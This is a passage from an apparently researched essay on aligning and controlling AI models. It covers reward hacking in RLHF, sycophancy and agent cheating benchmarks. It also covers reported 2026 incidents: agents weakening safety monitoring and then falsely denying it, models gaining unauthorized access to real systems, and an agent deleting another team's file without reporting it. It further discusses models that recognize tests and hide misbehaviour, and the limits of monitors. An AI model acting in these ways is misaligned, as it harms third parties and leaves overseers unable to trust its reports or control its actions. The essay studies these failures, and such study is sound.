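Forecasts are weakest for the abilities that matter most for control. Developers can measure addition at every model size, but a small model that can't break into a computer network at all scores zero on every attempt. To get a trend, researchers have to divide the attack into steps and test each one, which means guessing how a more capable model would proceed. They also have to elicit the model's full ability, which is harder if the model detects that it is being tested.

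## Why a better predictor need not do what its makers want

A developer that could forecast every ability of its next model would still not know whether the model would use those abilities as intended. For a language model, this problem of direction starts with the training objective. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to what people wrote, regardless of whether it is true or false, helpful or dangerous.

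### What pretraining rewards

Suppose the training text contains a certain question many times, and 70% of the answers repeat a popular mistake. A model gives the mistake a probability p and the correct answer a probability 1 − p. If each answer is a single token, the average loss is

loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest, at 0.61 nats, when the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 3.23 nats, so training would push it back towards the mistake. More scale brings a model closer to the lowest possible loss, which here means repeating the mistake about as often as people do. A program that always picked the model's most probable answer would make the mistake every time.

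On most subjects, predicting text accurately also gives users what they want. For example, people who mention the capital of France usually get it right. The two conflict when many writers are wrong, or when the most likely continuation is not what the user wants.

Brown and colleagues recognized part of this problem in the GPT-3 paper. They pointed out that the training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Training therefore penalizes the model no more for getting a dose wrong in a medical answer than for failing to predict an equally surprising adjective. They also thought that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better understood as acting towards goals than as making predictions. They suggested several remedies, including learning the objective from people. They discussed the mismatch as a limit on what prediction could achieve and did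 not present it as a danger.

Two years later, other OpenAI researchers were more blunt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). They called the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In one of their examples, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. That is a reasonable prediction for a web page, where one writing exercise often follows another. In another example, GPT-3 was asked what a list in a piece of code was for and produced four multiple-choice options, although it answered the question in about half of its other tries.

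### When larger models were less truthful

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two kinds of false answer. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, a kind of error that a better predictor should make less often. But GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which many people believe and write. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods and expected larger models to produce more of them.

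TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family modelled on GPT-3 but trained on different text, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The most truthful model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy. It was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

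When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested answered, "You smash a mirror." A model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the full GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure, which counted an answer as truthful if it said nothing false. "No comment" therefore passed, and small models gained from giving uninformative answers. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which removed this advantage. Larger models still did worse, but no model did significantly better than guessing.

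The choice of questions also makes the largest GPT-3 look worse than it would on a fair sample. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, then threw out those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. That left 437, and they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. This selection explains the same trend in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J less convincingly, because those models played no part in it. Larger models also did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no popular misconception, so odd wording probably didn't cause the trend.

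The decline did not continue indefinitely. DeepMind's Gopher later did better than chance on the test. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 models that had only been through pretraining. Among eight small and medium-sized Pythia models, those with higher scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, had lower scores on TruthfulQA. Among larger models, the two scores rose together. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline. Some turning points are estimated from only three or four models, and the families differ in more than their data. Even so, the comparison is evidence against a general law that truthfulness falls with scale.

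### Learning what people prefer

The main remedy is to replace the objective. OpenAI first applied the idea to GPT-2, in a version with 774 million parameters. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained it in three steps:

1. The language model wrote four continuations of a passage, and a paid worker chose the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each text a score r, and its estimate of the probability that people would choose text b was e^(r_b) / Σ e^(r_i), where the sum runs over all four texts. With only two texts to choose from, scores of 2 and 1 would mean that people prefer the first 73% of the time.
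3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce texts with higher scores.

The workers compared texts because they found it hard to give consistent marks out of ten. The reward model was necessary because the third step used two million texts, far more than people could judge. The largest experiments used only 60,000 human choices.

The reward in the third step also included a penalty:

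R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, making a text ten times as probable as it was under the original model lowers its score by 0.23 points. In a trial that rewarded a cheerful tone without this penalty, the model wrote gibberish that included "easily easily easily". The scoring program rated the gibberish highly because it had learned to judge only ordinary prose.

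With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue stories cheerfully, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. But after 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize. People still preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The training succeeded in teaching the model what the workers rewarded, but that was different from what the researchers wanted.

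In a more dramatic case, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was trained to get the lowest ratings. Workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

### Why this seemed to need large models

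Several people who worked on GPT-3, including Brown, Radford and Amodei, also co-wrote the 2019 study. Some of them wanted to build larger models partly so that they could use human feedback. In *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, an unlabelled transcript of a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders on the site Coconote, one of them recalls an earlier fear that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with people. Language models offered a way to avoid this, because a system that predicts human writing has to learn much of what people leave unsaid. The speaker called learning from human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models were not smart enough for it.

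People whose company depends on the idea recalled this years later. But the 2019 study had already argued that people express complex values in language, and that feedback methods would need language for this reason. Larger models should also help because the reward model starts as a copy of the language model, so a better language model makes it more likely to interpret the answers it scores correctly.

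Understanding what people want is different from acting on it. A model that can describe a popular misconception may still repeat it when the context makes it the likely continuation. Researchers hoped that scale would give models this understanding and that a little further training would make them act on it.

### InstructGPT and the cost of alignment

Ouyang and colleagues tried this on GPT-3 and called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on them. The contractors then ranked answers in sets of four to nine, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to tune the models to get high scores from the reward model.

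The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. In 85% of comparisons, they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was prompted with examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

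The small model used what ability it had in the way people asked, but the comparison does not show that it was more capable. The result confirms that scale alone had done little to make models follow instructions, and suggests that, at this level of ability, the problem took few resources to reduce.

The preferences used to train InstructGPT came from contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They followed OpenAI's instructions when comparing responses to requests from its customers. Under those instructions, they favored answers that admitted uncertainty, which may be why InstructGPT declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. It also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

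Developers would be reluctant to adopt a correction that made models less useful. Researchers call this loss of ability an alignment tax. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the last step of training.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found that the alignment tax shrank as models grew. They gave Anthropic's models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a 4,600-word prompt of fictional conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt improved the models' choices between better and worse replies, and larger models benefited more. It made small models worse at other tasks, apparently because it confused them, but large models did about as well as before.

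Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA with this prompt. The trend that had alarmed Lin and colleagues therefore depended partly on which answers the text before the question made likely. But Askell and colleagues warned that a prompt may only get a model to imitate an honest speaker. The model's answers might still imply, for example, that it can book a flight when it cannot.

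### Rewarding approval

Human feedback introduces its own mismatch, because people do not always prefer the correct answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five AI assistants they tested showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe, across four kinds of writing task. In existing records of human judgments, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and training a model to score higher with the reward model sometimes made it less truthful.

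Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgments were probably part, but not all, of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of rolling back a public version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

A larger model does not remove this problem. A reward model that better predicts human judgments also better predicts when people will fall for flattery. Canale lists two studies that found more sycophancy in larger language models. But the second, which tested Google models of up to 540 billion parameters, also found that training on easily produced artificial examples reduced it.

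### Which failures grow with scale

Canale's review of earlier work found trends in both directions for most kinds of failure. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, as the boat in OpenAI's racing game did. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

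| Failure | Worse with scale | Better with scale |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | The largest models with only pretraining were the least truthful | Larger models' confidence matched their accuracy better |
| Jailbreaks | Larger models gave in after fewer examples in a long prompt | Models trained on human feedback became harder to break between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters |
| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploited badly chosen rewards | Larger reward models were better guides for training |
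| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models | With a good lie detector in training, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters |

Most of these comparisons cover two to five model sizes from one family. They also measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a single answer on whether scale makes models safer.

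Canale proposed measuring the effort needed to bring each failure down to a fixed level, and fitting

B = a × N^α,

where B is the effort, N is the model's size, and a and α are fitted numbers. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about the model's own dispositions. At 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much corrective training. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, too close to 1 for Canale to say which side it fell on.

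These numbers are encouraging for truthfulness, but they come from one training method and simple two-choice tests, and the effort rose faster among the larger models. Also, if each kind of failure has its own exponent, the total effort eventually grows at the rate of the fastest-growing kind, which may be too small to notice in small models. Canale makes no claim about the leading models.

Comparisons between finished models suggest that training influences behavior more than size does. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models would continue a misaligned course of action already under way. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided doing so about 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger but older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Release date predicted the results better than size did. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios in which an AI agent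 could misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 62.1% of the time on average. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because models from different companies and years differ in many ways.

### Wrong goals and random failures

A failure can come from consistent pursuit of the wrong thing or from unpredictable behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors:

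error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same between attempts, such as choosing the same wrong option every time, and variance is the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

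Hägele and colleagues inferred that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their result is some evidence against the most frightening version of the mismatch. However, they measured the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise simply because bias falls faster than variance. Their tasks also had known correct answers, and models had little to gain from pursuing a hidden aim. Reward hacking remains important. Hägele and colleagues thought that, if the result held, research on badly chosen rewards mattered relatively more, because those errors come from the training target itself.

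### How often models cheat

An AI agent's cheating is easier to measure than its goals. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

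Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so cheating rates can differ nearly eightfold even between models from one company. The low rates also show that highly capable models don't have to cheat often.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text while following set rules, and every model tried to break the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, across 475 runs each. CyberScoop reported that cheating was unrelated to capability and that the researchers attributed it to training methods. But even if the rate stays the same, cheating can become more effective as models become more capable.

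When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thought some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

### Situations nobody tested

A rate of 0.8% is an achievement, but it applies only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and even there it would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million runs. A small test can also miss cheating by chance. A model with a true rate of about 2% could complete 125 independent runs without cheating once.

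More runs would fix that, but they would not fix a gap in the scenarios. Suppose a model behaves well in 999 out of every 1,000 kinds of situation and always cheats in the remaining one. A test with 25 kinds chosen at random would miss it 97.5% of the time, no matter how often each scenario was repeated. Test designers do better than random choice because they look for situations where a model is likely to cheat. But they can include only the situations they think of, and a more capable model may find opportunities to cheat that they missed.

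Canale's experiment with a planted backdoor shows how a fault can escape correction in this way. When the researcher knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training that did not use the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes. Because Canale planted the fault, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise on their own.

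Developers can also make a test less informative by training on it, because the model may learn the right behaviour for those tasks and little else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, though a developer can still train on similar ones. A model that recognizes a test might also behave differently in ordinary use, and Canale cites evidence that larger models are better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

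Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that if very capable systems turn out to be impossible to control, the evidence might look reassuring until someone builds one. Good results from weaker models can't rule out that possibility, but they aren't evidence for it either, since safe models would produce the same results.

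## From text predictor to agent that people must oversee

GPT-3 could only write text, and that text had no effect unless a person acted on it. The worry about control mostly concerned agents, systems that carry out long tasks on real computers without a person approving each step. A third reason for worry was therefore that a good enough text predictor would become an agent, and that people would struggle to oversee it.

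### Imitating people who pursue goals

Branwen made the first argument in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The appendix is undated, but it discusses SayCan, a Google robot project from 2022. It was therefore written at least two years after GPT-3 and is not evidence of what people believed in 2020.

People wrote the training text, and much of it describes people who want something, make a plan and change the plan when it fails. The argument is that to predict such text well, a model has to predict what a person with a certain goal would do next. Engineers already use a similar method on purpose in behavioural cloning, where a program learns to drive or play a game by imitating records of someone else doing it. Branwen argued that pretraining is behavioural cloning from a huge number of people, real and fictional, and that a prompt selects which of them the model imitates. Those people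 include villains, so a prompt could lead the model to imitate one.

Branwen wrote, "A sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent." In Branwen's view, whether writing a plan amounts to acting on it depends only on whether something carries out the text. The SayCan engineers, for example, connected a language model to a robot. When someone asked for a can of Coke, the robot worked out the steps with the help of camera images, and it often found the can and brought it back.

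Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in July 2020, some were using it to operate web browsers. Branwen expected people to turn tools into agents whenever they could, because a model that can carry out a task is more useful than one that only explains how to do it.

This prediction has held up well. In October 2025, Clark said that coding agents were already speeding up work at the AI laboratories and writing substantial parts of the software used to train their successors. A year later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized complaints about Anthropic from a critic, Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

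Branwen also considered whether developers could prevent agency by removing human text from the training data, and concluded that this was not guaranteed to work. People often predict mindless things by treating them as if they had aims, as when they say that a river seeks the lowest point. Physicists use an exact version of this shortcut when they find the path of light through water by looking for the quickest route instead of following the light step by step. A network trained on many different physical systems might learn a general form of the shortcut, and a procedure for working out how a system would reach a goal is close to planning. Branwen conceded that a network trained only on the orbit of Pluto would not need the shortcut, and that nobody knows how varied the training data would have to be for a network to learn it. This part of the argument is speculative, and it has mattered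 little in practice because developers train their leading models on human text.

### Simulators without aims

The writer janus, who had defended scale in the comments on nostalgebraist's post, saw the same models as simulators. On this view, a language model produces characters much as the laws of physics produce storms and people. The characters may have aims even though the model, like the laws of physics, has none.

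Branwen had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough start to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. The appendix quotes janus's objection that this is as unnatural as calling physics an agent that only cares about following its own laws. Janus considered the agent "at best" an epicycle, an extra part that makes a theory more complicated without improving it, and thought it could lead people to make dubious predictions. Branwen answered that treating a system as an agent is often the simplest way to predict it.

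Janus's description fits a model that has only been through pretraining. If we gave such a model the record of a chess game between two beginners, we would expect it to continue with beginners' moves, because those are likely. It would not be trying to win for either side. A developer of such a model would have less reason to fear an aim that persists across conversations, and more reason to worry about which characters a prompt might bring up. But even a temporary character can do lasting damage, such as spending a user's money if the user has connected the model to a bank account.

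The description fits the models of 2026 less well. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at long tasks, whether or not a typical writer would have succeeded. For example, a model rewarded for winning at chess will stop imitating beginners. Developers now deliberately train models to be persistent, a trait Branwen expected to come from imitation, so the argument that these systems are agents no longer depends on who was right about GPT-3.

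### The boat and the grandmaster

The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race became a standard example of why agents are hard to control. Amodei and Clark described it in an OpenAI blog post in December 2016. Amodei said at the time that he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". In 2025, Clark argued that there is no real difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that only correlates with being helpful.

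The comparison works well for the problem of direction, since both systems are trained to raise a score that stands in for what people want. It works less well for oversight, because a chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that something was wrong, because people know what a race looks like. The contractors who compare a chatbot's answers sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one without noticing the error.

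Anthropic compares this harder case to a chess novice judging a grandmaster. But a novice who can't judge the moves can still see who won, and people can likewise oversee very capable systems when the result is easy to check. For example, a computer can check the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from Anthropic's models, so nobody needs to read every line. Oversight is much harder when a bad result takes years to appear, or when the harm is a side effect that nobody is looking for. The agent in Gray Swan's test freed up storage space by deleting another team's file, and a check of the storage space alone would have passed it.

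Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some problems might not appear until AI systems could understand their own situation, deceive people or devise strategies that people could not follow.

### The incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the companies were reporting real failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported on one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, but the company took two months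 to detect and report it.

On 20 October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Both the interference with monitoring and the false denial make agents harder to oversee.

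Four earlier incidents were of a more serious kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

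The search for these incidents shows how much work oversight now involves. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, which it disclosed in July. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

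So Anthropic relied on its own AI to check its own AI. This is reasonable, much as a chess novice might use a chess program to judge a grandmaster. But the novice needs some reason to trust the program, and a reviewer from the same family of models may share the faults it is supposed to find. This is less of a problem when the evidence is clear, such as a connection to an outside system, than when the reviewer has to judge whether an agent's explanation is honest.

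People disagreed about what caused the four incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin's list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

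The second account is more convincing. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and they had a partial excuse for attacking them because they had been told that everything was simulated. Neither applies to another incident, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there. That model was also running without its usual safeguards, so these cases don't show how often a released product would do the same.

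The boat could also be described as willing to do harm for a narrow task, but it could crash only into walls in a game.

### Models that recognize tests

Developers decide how much freedom to give a model partly by testing it. This works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Clark noted in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed many more signs of situational awareness than earlier models. It sometimes seemed to act as though it knew that it was an AI system and what was happening to it. This behaviour concerned Clark whether the model was conscious or only playing a part, because it came from a process that nobody could fully explain or predict.

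An experiment on the same model by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic illustrates the problem for testing. Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of cases on an alignment test, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to partly suppress this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

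A perfect score had therefore concealed some bad behaviour. The true rate in ordinary use could be above or below 8%. The researchers only partly suppressed the recognition, so the figure could be too low. Changing a model's internal activity can also disturb its behaviour in other ways. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone. It would produce the same numbers if it had learned in training that certain puzzles call for exemplary conduct.

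The cybersecurity incidents involved the opposite mistake, because the models were told they were in a simulation when their actions had real effects. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is dangerous in ordinary use, and making tests more realistic helps with that problem. A model that treats real situations as exercises is also dangerous. To avoid this, it has to behave as if its actions might be real even when told they are not.

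### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic publishes its own case for the safety of its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the summer of 2026, Anthropic rated it "low". The two reports cover different models and may not use the words in exactly the same way, but an increase is what one would expect as models become more capable.

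Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims that support one another. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they did have such a misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on people being able to contain it.

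The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than their developers realize. It includes Claude's assessment of the report's argument.

METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training had made them trustworthy or safeguards would stop them. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public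 version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Because Anthropic could have blocked it, the review's criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

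If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, that reassurance lasts only until they become more capable, and someone has to notice when they do. METR (2026) found this difficult in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. It still misread subtle instructions at times and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR believed the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also had to draw on past trends and information from Anthropic.

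In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access to the company's data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. These findings are consistent, since an early warning should come before the danger does. But they mean that the company and its outside reviewer could examine the same models and disagree about whether the warning should have been triggered.

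### Looking inside the models

If a model's behaviour in tests is an uncertain guide, another approach is to examine its internal workings, which is called interpretability. A developer has every number inside its model and can record every calculation, far more than anyone can do with a human employee. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site of Anthropic's interpretability team, calls it a surprising fact about these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

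For years the interpretability team's main goal was to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was now concentrating on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanation had proved difficult. Nanda and colleagues had reported a similar change a year earlier at Google DeepMind, another leading group in the field.

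The team has made more progress in translating parts of a model's internal activity into words, using tools such as the Jacobian lens. A Transformer processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in each number would affect the model's later output, then average the results over many passages. The average works as a rough dictionary from that layer's numbers to words. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" partway through the calculation, even though the model writes only "Austin".

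Some passages add so much noise that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sorted each layer's activity into groups of similar cases, made a separate dictionary for each group, and combined them in a way that mostly discards the bad ones. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. They presented this as an early result, like those colleagues share at a lab meeting.

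Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, and it uses interpretability to investigate incidents. These tools can suggest what a model was representing when it acted, which helps investigators distinguish a misunderstanding from an attempt to hide something. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also better at showing that a model represents an idea than at ruling it out. If "this is a test" appears in the readout, investigators have a lead, but its absence may mean either that the model does not represent the idea or that the tool missed it.

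The need for these tools is growing because an easier method, having people or other programs read the reasoning that models usually write out before they answer, may be getting less effective. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore lose some of their ability to read a model's reasoning before they have a dependable way to look inside the model.

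### The case for ordinary control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this approach focuses too much on the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies, as they have with other powerful technologies.

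Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, a capable system has only as much power as people give it. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving the systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training can make a model safe in every setting, so they would instead limit what it can access and do.

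Ordinary engineering offers many ways to oversee a model that fall between trusting it completely and having a person approve every action. A company can give a program access only to what its task requires, a principle called least privilege in computer security. It can audit a system before use, monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong. A simpler and more reliable AI system can monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

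They also expected businesses to want it, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their example was self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left the business.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They replied that no organisation would give important powers to a system that had not first proved itself on smaller tasks. A robot that tried to steal paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be given such powers. They likewise took the boat race as a sign that agents trained to maximize a single score will be "more ineffective than they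 will be dangerous" in the real world. They considered deception an important engineering problem, but one where developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals.

In a speech later that year, Clark attacked a similar view without naming the essay. Clark said that some people want to believe AI is "just a machine, and machines are things we master", and replied that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that larger ones keep showing properties nobody planned. This argument is incomplete, because people also manage things they did not design, including livestock and economies. But it does explain why supervising such a system is unusual, because its makers have no specification to check it against.

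The events of 2026 give each side some support. Correct network configuration, a very ordinary safeguard, would have prevented the four cybersecurity incidents. The companies found and disclosed their failures, and the known harm was small. Using one AI system to review millions of records of another is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. But these companies had unusual expertise and strong reasons to be careful, and they still went months without basic safeguards.

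Two of the essay's assumptions have held up less well. The first is that a system earns trust by behaving well in less important settings. That works if its behaviour there predicts its behaviour elsewhere, and Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on a test it often recognized is evidence that it may not. The second is that being able to look inside a system gives people an advantage. It does, but the people who build the tools for this say it is not yet dependable.

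The second assumption is that risks come mainly from deployment to customers rather than from development. Customers adopt technology slowly, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes can do serious harm, and this gives regulators time to respond. But the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 occurred in testing and internal use, where a new model can start work on the day it is ready. In its own risk report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from outside use of its models unlikely compared with one from use inside the company. Slow adoption and market penalties for unsafe products offer little protection against a catastrophe from internal use, because the system may not be a product yet.

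## Why the control problem was called urgent, and what its holders did

A missing safety method is more urgent the sooner someone will need it. The people at OpenAI who worried about control had reason to think that money and competition would determine when that was, and that nobody would wait for safety research to be finished.

### A deadline set by budgets

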